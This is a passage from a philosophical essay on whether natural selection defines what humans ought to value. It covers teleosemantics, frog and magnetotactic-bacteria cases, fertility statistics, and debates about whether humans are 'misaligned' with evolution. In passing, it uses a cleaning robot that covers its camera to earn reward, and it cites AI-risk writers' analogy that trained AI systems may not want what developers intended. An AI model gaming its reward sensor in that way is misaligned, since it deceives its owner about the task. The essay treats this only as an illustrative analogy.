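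In replies written for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini complain that critics have misread them. They accept that one trait can cause reproductive success while its companion does not, and that scientists can find out which is which. But they claim that *natural selection* can't distinguish the two, since it can't run experiments, look inside the animal or ask whoever built it. Breeding, they add, doesn't raise this problem. People who bred animals for better wool or more milk also got floppy ears and curly tails, but we can ask them which traits they wanted.

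In *It Got Eaten*, Godfrey-Smith answers with an example about camouflage. Suppose an animal's outer colour always goes with a particular colour of some hidden internal part. A predator spots a badly camouflaged animal and eats it. The outer colour contributed to this death and the inner colour didn't. If that can be true of one animal, it can be true of a thousand, and then the better outer colour spreads and the inner colour that goes with it spreads too. Nothing else has to detect which colour mattered, because natural selection consists only of these lives and deaths.

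One more rejoinder in the paperback is that if "selection for pumping" simply means that pumping caused more reproduction, it explains nothing, just as being a bachelor doesn't explain why a man is unmarried. But biologists want to explain why animals today have hearts that pump. That is a different fact from hearts having once helped their owners to reproduce by pumping, which could have been true without hearts becoming common, for instance if animals hadn't inherited them. So the explanation isn't empty, and Sober is right on this point. Natural selection can favour one of two traits that always occur together, provided that only one of them affects reproduction.

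Intentions can still draw finer distinctions than causes can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports Fodor's point that we can think of a figure as having three sides without thinking of it as having three angles, whereas a history of selection presumably can't separate the two. This hardly matters for a standard, because no figure will ever have three sides without three angles, so nobody will need to know which of them counts.

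A more important difference appears in a toy that Sober uses to explain selection for a trait. The toy holds balls of three sizes, each a different colour, and a stack of discs whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. Shaking it sends the small green balls to the bottom and leaves the big red ones at the top. The toy sorts the balls by size, not colour. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that it could be selecting for big balls or for small ones, depending on what the user wants, since someone panning for gold wants the largest pieces and someone sifting flour wants the smallest. Sober agrees about the toy but thinks that nature is unambiguous, because there is selection for traits that promote survival and reproduction and never for traits that hinder them.

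### Flies, food and offspring

The balls reach the bottom of the toy because of one property, their size. But a trait usually helps a living thing through a series of effects, and each effect could reasonably be called what selection favoured.

Leopard frogs see poorly, and they shoot out their tongues at any small dark thing that moves past at the right distance, whether it is a fly or an air-gun pellet. (Real frogs eat various kinds of prey, but philosophers simplify the example by pretending that they eat only flies.) Past frogs that did this caught flies, which fed them, and so they left more offspring. The contrast between pumping and thumping doesn't help us say what this behaviour is for. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, responding to small dark things and swallowing something nutritious both contributed to the frogs' success, so neither merely accompanied the other.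 Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, borrows a description from the philosopher Karen Neander, in which the frog tracks small dark things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food.

A popular proposal for identifying what selection favoured is to ask what would have evolved if properties that normally occur together had been separated. If small dark things had been pellets rather than flies, frogs would not have evolved to snap at them. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles. This suggests that the target is flies. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes how the same test can also suggest that the target is food, since frogs would have evolved to catch some other food if flies had not been food. Goode and Griffiths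 (1995), in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, extended this reasoning until the frog's target was anything that increases its fitness. By the same reasoning, every trait of every organism would have that one target.

Goode and Griffiths took this as a sign that the test had gone wrong. The test works for rival explanations at the same level. A polar bear's coat is both warm and heavy. A light, warm coat would have spread and a heavy, cold one would not, so there was selection for warmth. But warmth and fitness aren't rivals, because the coat increased fitness *by* being warm. According to Goode and Griffiths, a neuroscientist can say that the frog detects small dark things, an ecologist that it detects flies, and a population geneticist that it detects whatever increases fitness. They call the indeterminacy "genuine" but "harmless".

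Artiga objects that this makes the frog's target depend on what the observer wants to explain. Biologists may be able to tolerate that, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find a standard in natural selection, because part of the standard would come from the observer's interests.

### When the links come apart

As long as small dark things are flies, flies are food and food leads to offspring, it makes no practical difference which of these the frog's snapping is for. It does make a difference if, for example, one frog swallows a pellet, another a poisonous fly, and a third, which is sterile, a healthy fly.

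| If snapping is for | Pellet | Poisonous fly | Healthy fly, sterile frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving things | Success | Success | Success |
| Flies | Failure | Success | Success |
| Food | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Offspring | Failure | Failure | Failure |

All the facts about the frogs' ancestry are the same in every row. Each link contributed to reproduction, but none of these facts determines how the links rank when they no longer occur together.

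The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a real case that the philosopher Fred Dretske made famous. Certain ocean bacteria thrive only where there is no oxygen, and they contain tiny magnets that respond to the earth's magnetic field and direct them down into oxygen-free mud. A person holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. The magnets have then failed if they are for finding oxygen-free mud, but they have worked perfectly if they are for following the local magnetic field.

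The human taste for sweetness can be analysed in the same way. It presumably spread because sweet foods supplied energy, and people with more energy raised more children. A sugar-free drink is sweet but supplies almost no energy. If selection was for seeking out sweet things, a person who enjoys the drink is doing what selection favoured. If it was for obtaining energy, their taste has misled them. If it was for raising children, the drink may be better than sugar, at least for someone who already eats too much.

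The case of the robot that throws a cloth over the camera also involves a chain. The owner rewards a low reading from the camera to get a tidy room, and may want a tidy room to impress visitors. But the owner can care about tidiness whether or not anyone visits, and this makes a tidy room the point in the chain at which the robot has succeeded. Nothing in the history of frogs obviously fixes such a point.

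Philosophers have tried to identify a definite target that natural selection favours. Neander puts the frog's target early in the causal chain, at small, dark, moving specks, because the frog's eye can respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrition, and a frog that snaps at a pellet isn't malfunctioning. Ruth Millikan puts it later, at food, because the parts of the frog that use the signal need food, however it looked. As Bergman recounts, each view tends to slide to an extreme. Neander's reasons for preferring dark specks to flies also seem to favour the pattern of light on the frog's retina over the specks. Millikan's reasons seem to lead to an absurdly demanding target. In Neander's example, a male hoverfly chases a female. His ancestors reproduced only when the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay her eggs, so by Millikan's reasoning he would apparently be making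 an error if a bat was about to eat the female he was chasing.

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, separates two problems. The first is whether the frog's signal is about the light on its retina or the fly, which are different links in a causal chain. Millikan's approach can settle this, because the fly is what goes into the frog's stomach. The second is which property of the fly the signal is about. The fly is small, nutritious and free of poison, and because all of these properties helped, Millikan's approach doesn't settle the question. Artiga thinks a better theory can solve this too. Bergman, who found no consensus in 2021, suggests that there is nothing to solve, because many words have borderline cases and are still meaningful, and a frog's signal may likewise be indeterminate between flies and food.

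### Reading "Mother Nature's" purposes

The frog may be a minor exception among biological purposes that are mostly clear, or it may show what they are all like. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, argues that we discover the purposes of "Mother Nature" as archaeologists discover those of strange objects, by assuming good design. In 1900 divers found an elaborate set of bronze gears, the Antikythera mechanism, in an ancient Greek shipwreck. It was almost certainly a model of the heavens. The evidence is that it would have been a good one, since the periods of its wheels match what Greek astronomers knew about the planets. A biologist who wonders why a bird lays four eggs reasons similarly, supposing that four is better than three or five and asking what would have to be true about food, energy and the survival of chicks for this to be so.

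The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that one can always make up a story of this kind. Dennett agrees that a plausible story need not be true, but he says it leads to further predictions, and when one of these fails, the biologist learns that something is missing. Even so, nobody seems to know what a turkey's wattles are for, and the plates on a stegosaurus were probably for regulating heat but may have been for defence. Dennett concludes that we have to give up the idea that "What is it for?" must have a single right answer.

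This method is poorly suited to showing that a creature has gone wrong. When birds don't lay the number of eggs calculated to be best, Dennett's biologist looks for a subtler account of the problem they face rather than concluding that they are badly designed. Someone who interpreted human tastes the same way would respond to each apparent failure by looking for a purpose that the taste does serve. That may be good biology, but for something to be a standard for human values, it must be possible for those values to fall short of it.

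Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, thinks that Dennett leaves too much to interpretation. What a trait was selected for depends on what happened to past organisms, whether or not we have evidence of it. If every stegosaurus fossil vanished tomorrow, that wouldn't change what effects the animal's plates had.

Millikan also thinks that where the facts about a trait's purpose are themselves unclear, the unclarity is confined to that trait. Doubt about what a frog's tongue is for does not spread to its heart, because nature has no beliefs and draws no inferences. Some philosophers hold that a person's beliefs are different, since the meaning of each depends on the meanings of many others, and an interpreter could reassign all of them together and still make equally good sense of the person. A peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate, and other traits may be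 compromises between the demands of ice ages and those of the warm periods between them. Such traits may have no single purpose, but this does not make the purpose of the peacock's eye any less clear. Millikan accepts that it is vague whether the frog's signal is about flies, nutrition or certain proteins, and regards this as another local problem.

Some purposes extend to new situations. Humans were never selected for digesting chips or chocolate mousse, but Millikan says that the human digestive system is designed to digest them because they are among the foods that its general design covers. On the other hand, every mechanism is designed to work only in conditions like those in which it evolved. We are good at telling people apart by their faces, but identical twins confuse us, and widespread cloning would confuse us more. A stereoscope shows each eye a different picture, but the viewer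 sees a single scene. There may be no answer to which picture the viewer is seeing, since eyes evolved in a world where both faced the same scene.

Millikan seems to be right that the indeterminacy is local. Doubts about the frog's tongue are no reason to doubt that hearts are for pumping blood. But the indeterminacy arises in the very cases where we would need a standard for human values. People wonder whether their tastes have gone wrong mainly when circumstances have changed, as with the sugar-free drink, so that one link in the chain no longer leads to the next. Natural selection therefore only partly passes the test of definite content. There are facts about what it favoured in the past, and sometimes about what this implies for new cases, but often nothing determines which link matters now.

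### Interpreting designers

Dennett argues that human designers' intentions need interpreting too. If so, it would be unfair to hold this against natural selection. Dennett was once umpiring at first base in a baseball game and, on a close call, gave the thumbs-up signal for "out" while shouting "Safe!" Asked which was meant, Dennett couldn't say. Dennett finally settled on "safe", reasoning, as anyone else on the field could have, that a practised speaker and unpractised signaller was more likely to have got the word right.

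Even a very good brain scan might not have revealed what the umpire intended. If the scan found something like a sentence in the umpire's brain, someone would still have to interpret it. The scan might also find two sentences, one for each call. Dennett believes that in such a case there may be no deeper fact about what the person meant. He also does not accept that an inventor has the last word on what an invention is for.

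This narrows the contrast between a designer and natural selection, but doesn't remove it. Dennett allows that someone who writes a shopping list nearly always knows what it means better than anyone else. Even in a case the owner never foresaw, such as the covered camera, the owner's verdict will usually fit everything else the owner says and does about the room. The umpire's intention was unclear because two signs of it conflicted, but with the frog, all the signs can agree and still leave open whether natural selection favoured catching flies or catching food. So a designer's intention is usually more definite than anything in natural selection, though they differ only in degree.

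### Are people artefacts of selection?

Dennett goes further and calls people artefacts that natural selection designed. In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, Nanay (2006) examines how Dennett uses this idea. Many philosophers think a computer's states are about things only because a programmer made them so, whereas human thoughts are about things in their own right. Dennett replies that human thoughts also get their meaning from a designer, natural selection. This can be true only if natural selection at least helps to explain why human minds are as they are, and Nanay points out that philosophers of biology disagree about how much it can explain.

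Sober holds that selection changes how common a trait is by removing some individuals, but cannot explain why any individual has the traits it has. Suppose a mutation gives an animal sharper teeth. She survives and has a daughter with sharp teeth, while her brother, who lacks the mutation, starves. The daughter has sharp teeth because she inherited her mother's mutation, and her uncle's death made no difference to them. Similarly, a choir's auditions explain why everyone in the choir can sing, but not why any particular member can.

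Neander replies that selection can help to explain an individual's traits when it is cumulative, with each generation building on changes in the last. Complex organs need many mutations in succession. If selection has already made the early ones common, the next can occur in many more animals, which makes it much more likely that any animal will have them all. Nanay also disagrees with Sober, but on the grounds that resources are limited. If the uncle had lived, he might have eaten the food his niece depended on. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, argues that Nanay's critique misses Sober's question, which was why an individual has its traits rather than the very same individual having different ones. If the uncle had lived, his niece might have starved, but she would not have had blunt teeth as a result.

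Dennett's argument probably doesn't depend on whether selection explains why a particular person has a trait. Nanay concedes that it would be enough if selection explained why minds of a certain kind are common among human beings, and Sober doesn't deny that selection explains how common traits are. This also seems to be enough for a standard for human values in general. If selection explains why most people have a sweet tooth, we can ask what sweet tooths are for without settling why any particular person has one.

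Nanay's second objection is harder to set aside. To say what a person's heart is for, we look at what past hearts did, so we must already know which past organs count as hearts. Shape is a poor guide, since a fish's heart differs from a mammal's and a malformed heart is still a heart. Descent isn't enough either, because an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but isn't a foreleg. We could distinguish them by saying that wings are for flying and forelegs are for walking, but that assumes the functions we are trying to identify. This circularity may be harmless for hearts, because hardly anyone disputes which organs are hearts. It is more troublesome for something like devotion to a football club. Before we can ask what natural selection favoured it for, we have to decide whether it is the same trait as an ancestor's loyalty to a band of hunters, or a new trait that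 grew out of it as the wing grew out of the foreleg.

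## Do humans fall short of evolution's standard?

If we grant, despite these difficulties, that inclusive fitness is the standard for human values, we can ask how well humans meet it. Much of the recent argument comes from writers on AI risk. Natural selection shaped humans somewhat as training shapes an AI system, yet humans don't seem to want descendants above all else. Nate Soares, one of these writers, takes this as a warning that an AI system may not want what its developers trained it for. Others reply that humans have served fitness extremely well. We can judge the claim about humans separately from what the comparison implies about AI.

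### Condoms, sperm banks and birth rates

Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and they can't work out how either leads to descendants. Humans understand the connection, but they haven't started eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. Instead, "they invent condoms", as Soares writes in a passage quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023).

Soares also describes some offers that anyone who cared only about fitness would accept. One is to swap the enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a mechanical ability to find safe places with plenty of food, along with enough extra sex appeal to make up for any lost charm. Another is to die at once, so that one's atoms can go into something that spreads one's genes as effectively as possible. Most people would turn both down, so they clearly don't want what evolution's standard requires. Whether they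 would be making a mistake depends on the standard's authority.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, thinks human behaviour diverged from fitness late. He attributes this to contraception and other modern technology, which arrived almost all at once by evolutionary standards, rather than directly to farming. The biologist Richard Alexander (1979) saw culture as the cumulative result of people maximising their inclusive fitness, but he linked pleasure to reproductive success only in past environments and allowed that people today may pursue surrogates for it.

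Sperm donation is a stronger example than condoms, because it takes a man so little effort. Yet Britain is short of donors. A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* points out that a donor can father hundreds of children, and the mothers will bring them up. Since most men have one or two, this could increase a donor's fitness more than a hundredfold. By comparison, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread with an advantage of about 5%, which the commenter ranks among the largest found in human evolution.

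Only a few men can father a large number of children by donating sperm, because if millions volunteered, they would have to share the same mothers and most would gain very little. But any man who could donate now and doesn't is passing up a chance to spread his genes, which he would hardly do if he wanted that above all. Jacob Cannell, who defends humanity's record in the 2023 dialogue, mentions men who donate for little or no money, and some who have committed serious crimes to father more children this way. His opponent, who writes as TekhneMakre, accepts that most of these men probably count as trying to maximise their fitness, as do women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but thinks there are very few such people.

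Worldwide, the average woman had five children in the 1960s, according to UN figures that Università Cattolica (2025) reports. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still its latest full set of estimates, gives 3.31 births per woman for 1990 and 2.25 for 2024. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself where few people die young, and Deseret News (2024) puts the replacement rate for the whole world at 2.2. N-IUSSP's *Did you know?* reports that by 2024 the birth rate was below 2.1 in 131 of 237 countries and areas, which had 68% of the world's people.

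The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think that humanity is likely below replacement in 2026, which has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. In their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. If so, people are weighing children against other things they want and choosing the other things more often.

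### More than eight billion people

Cannell thinks all this is irrelevant. Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and by that measure humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical great ape species. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses UN projections, puts the July 2026 population at 8.30 billion. Cannell argues that if intelligence usually made animals lose interest in reproducing, we would expect to find the ruins of cities built by extinct intelligent dinosaurs or elephants, and we don't. It also doesn't matter that many people have no children, because in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection depends on some variants failing.

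However, population size is a poor guide to what a creature values. A comment on Cannell's essay proposes measuring a species' success by its total body weight, and notes that only cattle then do better than humans, because people breed them for food. The cattle's own wants had very little to do with that success. Human wants did contribute to human numbers, since people chose to build farms and hospitals. But TekhneMakre objects that people develop technology for their own reasons, and that the extra copies of their DNA are a side effect that may not last.

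TekhneMakre also denies that selection favours large populations, and gives the example of a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than the rest of the species, while each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Suppose, for instance, that each animal has a single parent and a fraction *p* of the animals carry the gene. An animal without it leaves 2 − 1.2*p* surviving young, and a carrier leaves 10% more.

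| | Without the gene | With the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Gene very rare | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gene nearly universal | 0.8 | 0.88 |

Carriers do better in both rows, so the gene spreads through the species. But once it has spread, each animal leaves fewer than one successor on average, and the species dwindles. A gene with the reverse effects would help the species but still disappear.

Plants may provide a real case. Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) borrows an example from a biology textbook, in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The taller plants take over, but once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and each has less energy left for fruit.

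Cannell answers that counting only a gene's share of the population has absurd results. A gene that cut a species from a million animals to ten, but was present in all ten, would get a perfect score. If it killed the last ten as well, there would be no share to measure. Cannell adds that groups and species also compete, so selection acts against genes that ruin them. TekhneMakre accepts that this happens but thinks the vast majority of selection takes place within a species. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby complains about an older habit of explaining traits by the good they did for others, as if plants made oxygen so that animals could breathe. Biologists who think this way can credit selection with almost any good outcome, and could easily do the same with a large human population.

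### Breeding moths

Cannell and TekhneMakre disagree about how to count fitness, but both treat it as what selection favours. Sotala argues that selection favours traits, such as a particular colour, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them.

Suppose someone breeds moths for lightness. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant that makes them light, 48 have one copy and one of the dark variant, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder keeps every moth that looks light enough, which is all of the 36, three quarters of the 48 and half of the 16. If each of these 80 moths passes on 100 copies, the next generation gets 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The light variant's share has risen from 60% to 67.5%. Its fitness is 45 (5,400 copies from the original 120), and the dark variant's is 32.5 (2,600 from 80).

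These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favoured light moths, but the breeder wanted pale moths, not fit ones. Sotala points out that the arithmetic would be the same if birds did the choosing. When soot blackened English cities, birds overlooked dark peppered moths, which became common. When the air cleared, selection favoured light moths and they took over again. *Concepts of fitness and selection* similarly argues that under four major definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, it measures the intensity of selection, and that the basic theory of evolution can be stated without mentioning fitness.

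On this view, we should measure people against the particular traits that selection favoured, such as wanting sex, wanting children and looking after them. Sotala thinks people still want these things, and cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of those polled neither had children nor wanted any.

People also limited their families long before modern contraception. Drawing on the book *The Anthropology of Childhood*, Sotala describes foragers for whom each extra child is a burden to feed and carry. The Aché of Paraguay disposed of about a fifth of their children, and during one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Farmers, whose children can work, have larger families. Sotala concludes that people evolved to weigh children against other things according to their circumstances, and that a couple in a modern city who stop at one child are still doing this.

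In a reply to Sotala, a commenter called leogao agrees that people have kept the drives that selection gave them, but says these drives now lead to fewer children. Leogao also denies that the moths' colour is an arbitrary target. A breeder could choose light or dark at random, but dark moths spread in sooty cities because they survived and reproduced better there, and light ones spread later for the same reason. This seems right, and it means that survival and reproduction, rather than colour, explain both changes. Sotala accepts that old motives can have new consequences for fitness, and disputes only the stronger claim that people now do things completely divorced from what selection favoured.

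### Traits and molecules

The essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises a different objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that the book wrongly treats the goal of evolution as making more copies of a molecule. The essay quotes a passage that allows that people may want to pass on some of their traits and then asks, "But genes, specifically?" The word "gene" can mean either a unit of heredity, which Gregor Mendel studied in peas, or a stretch of DNA. An animal could make extra copies of its DNA in every cell using few extra resources, but this wouldn't spread any trait, and selection wouldn't favour it. So wanting to pass on one's traits is already wanting to pass on one's genes, in the sense relevant to evolution.

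The point about molecules is correct and weakens one of Soares's arguments. Soares doubts that parents would mind much if their children moved to silicon and left their genomes behind. But if the children kept their inherited traits and could pass them on, fitness in the relevant sense might not fall.

The essay goes too far when it adds that most people want their genes to spread because they want a future with many people like themselves. Natural selection works on differences between individuals. Someone who hopes future people will have two hands and a sense of humour isn't favouring their own family over the neighbours, because the neighbours have those traits too. To want fitness, they would have to want the traits that set their family apart to become more common at other people's expense. TekhneMakre is revolted by the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of TekhneMakre,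 and many people would presumably feel the same about copies of themselves. Many people also adopt children, with whom they may share no recent ancestors, and love them as their own.

### Four ways to keep score

The two sides use at least four measures of how well humans do by evolution's standard, and each gives a different result for the same people.

| Measure | Evidence | Do humans fall short? |
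|---|---|---|
| What individuals want | Most want two or three children | Yes, if they should want as many descendants as possible |
| Children born against children possible | 2.25 per woman, against 5 in the 1960s | Yes, by about half or more |
| Spread of traits | Traits that lead to larger families gain on the rest | Many individuals do, but humanity as a whole cannot |
| Number of humans | 8.3 billion | No |

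Some of the evidence about what people want comes from a survey of 14,000 people by UNFPA, the UN's population agency. Most people see two or three children as ideal, according to Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis*. That is far fewer than many of them could have, and wanting three children isn't the same as wanting to spread one's genes. But if the standard were only that people want some children, most would meet it.

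The 1960s average of five births per woman is a cautious benchmark for what is possible, since the whole world managed it with worse medicine. More of those children died young, however, so the gap in survivors is smaller than the gap in births. A dozen children per woman would be a more ambitious benchmark, and 2.25 is less than a fifth of that. But people who pursued random goals would raise hardly any children, because a baby needs years of care. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* writes that humans are doing "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum", and that whether to call this aligned or misaligned is a matter of interpretation.

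Some of the shortfall has little to do with what people value. UNFPA's respondents live with high rents, insecure jobs and a shortage of suitable partners, so someone who wants three children may have one. It's also unclear whether a stronger desire for children would have led to more of them. The essay suggests that people who cared more about reproducing might have put less effort into their communities and technology, so fewer humans might be alive today. This would be another case in which motives that depart from fitness serve it better. But, as the same commenter objects, it's hard to see how anyone could measure this.

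If the measure is the spread of traits, the worldwide fall in births makes no difference by itself. In a population split equally between two types of people, where children take after their parents, one type might average 2 children and the other 3. A generation later, the type with smaller families makes up 40% of the population, and after ten generations it makes up less than 2%. If both types have half as many children, averaging 1 and 1.5, the percentages come out the same but the population shrinks. A person who chooses to have no children falls short by this measure, unless they help their relatives have enough extra children to make up for it. Humanity as a whole can't fall short, because any fall in one type's share of the population is matched by a rise in the other's.

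This example assumes that parents reliably pass on whatever makes them want large families. One participant in the discussion of Cannell's essay doubts this, and thinks that groups with high birth rates differ from others mainly in culture. If so, their children may adopt their neighbours' habits, as the children of many such groups already have.

Humans look most successful by evolution's standard when measured by population, though this may not last. The UN (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall slightly by the end of the century. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026). Cannell judges humanity only on its history so far, not on forecasts. That is reasonable up to a point, but it makes the verdict depend on the date. A species that grew for 300,000 years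 and then died out would have counted as a success until shortly before its extinction.

### What a breeder could settle

TekhneMakre and Cannell disagree mainly about which facts should count as success, though they also differ over some of the facts, such as how much selection acts on groups. TekhneMakre doesn't dispute Cannell's population figures, and Cannell doesn't claim that most people consciously pursue fitness. Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that there are over eight billion people, that birth rates have fallen, that most people want some children, or that very few want as many as possible.

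A designer could settle what counts as success. Suppose two farmers have identical flocks of sheep and identical breeding records. One wants as many sheep as possible, and the other wants the descendants of a prize ram to replace every other line. If the ram's line takes over while both flocks shrink, the first farmer has failed and the second has succeeded. We would have to ask the farmers what they wanted to know this, because their flocks are the same. Humans have no designer to ask, and another decade of census data wouldn't show whether we should count people, families or wishes.

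The spread of traits arguably describes natural selection better than the other measures, because it is what natural selection consists of. But it gives little support to the claim that humanity has gone wrong. If people who don't want children leave few descendants and their traits become rarer, natural selection is working as usual. The measure also leaves open which creatures to count. Tailcalled's *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024) observes that evolution produced bacteria and trees as well as humans, so what it appears to favour depends on how much weight each gets. Evolution has no engineer who could settle the weights by saying that only humans were part of the project.

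By the end of the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre had reached a similar view and stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution in the ordinary sense, reasoning that evolution has no preferences about the long-run future. TekhneMakre now calls humans "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selected for one thing and produced creatures that pursue another. "Values-misaligned" is for cases in which an agent makes another agent that then overrides its maker's goals. A man who never donates to a sperm bank may be selection-misaligned, but he is not values-misaligned, because he has no maker whose goals he could override.

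## Does our evolved nature tell us what we ought to value?

Suppose biologists agreed on a single measure of fitness, and a man who could donate sperm but never does scored far below what he could achieve. He could accept the measurement and still ask why he should care. The cleaning robot's owner already has a reason to care about the camera's score, because he wants the tidy room it is meant to bring about. Fitness would have authority over the man only if falling short of it gave him a reason to change.

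### From "selection favoured it" to "we ought to want it"

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals reason for a while about what is so, and then slip into writing about what ought to be so without explaining how they got there. An argument from evolution can easily do the same:

1. Natural selection favoured people who wanted many children.
2. Therefore, people ought to want many children.

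The conclusion contains an "ought" that the premise lacks. The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that people ought to want whatever selection favoured wanting, but this premise has unpleasant consequences. In *Biological welfare economics*, Burnham and Phelan (2023) describe the chimpanzees of Ngogo in Uganda, who have killed more than 30 of their neighbours since 1999. After killing 13 members of one group, they expanded into their neighbours' land, enlarging their territory by 22%. Raids like these probably help the raiders to reproduce. If selection also favoured a taste for raiding in our own ancestors, the added premise would imply that we ought to want to kill our weaker neighbours. Anyone who accepts the premise for children but not for raids must be using some other standard to choose between them.

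In the robot's case, the owner's wish for a tidy room closes this gap, but hardly anyone wishes to maximise fitness. Facts about evolution can still matter when combined with aims people do have. Someone trying to eat less sugar may find it useful to learn why sugar is so tempting.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued against definitions that would close this gap, such as defining "good" as "favoured by natural selection". One of his targets was the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who seemed to treat "more evolved" and "better" as equivalent. Someone who knows that selection favoured raiding can still sensibly ask whether raiding is good, whereas nobody who knows that an animal is a vixen needs to ask whether it is a female fox, because those two expressions obviously mean the same thing.

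This argument proves less than Moore hoped. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it is, although the two words differ in meaning. Perhaps goodness could likewise turn out to *be* whatever selection favours. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, since this explains how the stuff in rivers and lakes behaves. What selection favours and what people judge to be good overlap only in part, and the raids are one of many places where they don't, so the evidence for a similar discovery about goodness is poor. (Moore's name for the mistake was the "naturalistic fallacy". Burnham and Phelan use the phrase for the simpler mistake of thinking that whatever is natural is good, to which they reply that smallpox is natural.)

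### Rebelling against the genes

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins described animals as "survival machines" for their genes, but he didn't think that people should therefore serve their genes. He ended the book by saying that humans can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators". Replicators are things that make copies of themselves, such as genes. Blackmore, in a review called *The Robot's Rebellion*, finds Dawkins's words stirring.

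The cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich took up the call in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), which attacks the comforting idea that genes exist to copy us. Parents pass on a random half of their genes, and the share halves with each generation, so by the fifth it is one thirty-second. Dawkins's example is Elizabeth II, who descended from William the Conqueror but quite probably carried none of his genes. People don't live on as copies in their descendants, and a gene can spread without benefiting its carriers.

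A gene has interests only in the sense that some outcomes lead to more copies of it. Those outcomes can be bad for the animal that carries it. An animal with one copy of a gene variant normally passes it to half of its sperm or eggs. Burnham and Phelan describe stretches of DNA, called killer meiotic drivers, that destroy the reproductive cells that don't inherit them. The driver can end up in all the surviving cells, but the animal loses up to half of its reproductive cells.

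In people, the conflict is mostly between automatic impulses and considered goals. Metapsychology's *The Robot's Rebellion*, another review of the book, explains that Stanovich thinks evolution gave people a set of fast mental systems that trigger behaviour without reflection. What these systems do for the genes usually helps the person too, but when the two interests conflict, the systems still serve the genes unless reasoning overrules them. Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* traces this part of the view to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished a desire from a desire about one's desires. A heroin addict may want heroin and also want not to want it. For Stanovich, people rebel by using this sort of reflection to set their own goals.

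"Rebellion" is a misleading word for this, because a rebel defies someone's orders and genes don't give orders. Stanovich's literal claim is that some of people's impulses defeat their goals because those impulses spread for other reasons. This is plausible, but the craving for heroin is a mistake because the addict wishes to be rid of it. The craving's origin explains why it is so hard to resist. A parent's love for a child presumably also spread because it helped genes to spread, and hardly any parent who learns this wishes to stop loving their child. So a want's evolutionary origin seems to count neither for it nor against it.

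### Can we trust wants that evolved as incentives?

Burnham and Phelan draw a stronger conclusion about *welfare economics*, which judges how well a society is doing by how satisfied its members are, by their own standards. A change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off is a *Pareto improvement*. According to a central theorem of the field, free exchange will bring about every such improvement if people know what is on offer, can strike bargains and don't affect bystanders. The theorem takes people's wants as given.

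One objection is that happiness is an unreliable sign that things are going well for the person who feels it, because it evolved as an incentive, as in Rayo and Becker's model. Women go through extreme pain to have children, and parents are on average no happier than other people. Users of heroin and fentanyl report some of the most intense pleasure there is. Pleasure also depends on how others are doing, so if half the country received free cars, the other half would probably feel worse off, and the gift would not be a Pareto improvement.

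Burnham and Phelan's largest case is Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 12,000 people that may be under water by 2070. A welfare economist would compare the cost of saving the islands with what the world's shoppers gain from slightly cheaper televisions and cars. Burnham and Phelan think this comparison could easily favour not saving Tuvalu. But it overstates what people gain from a new television, because they soon get used to it.

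They conclude that welfare economics can't establish what a society ought to do, though it can help predict how hard people will resist a policy. Rhino horn, for example, can cost over $100,000 a kilogram. That price is a good indication of how hard it will be to stop poachers, but it doesn't settle whether to save the rhinoceros. They also don't offer fitness as a substitute for satisfaction, writing that "biology provides no replacement framework".

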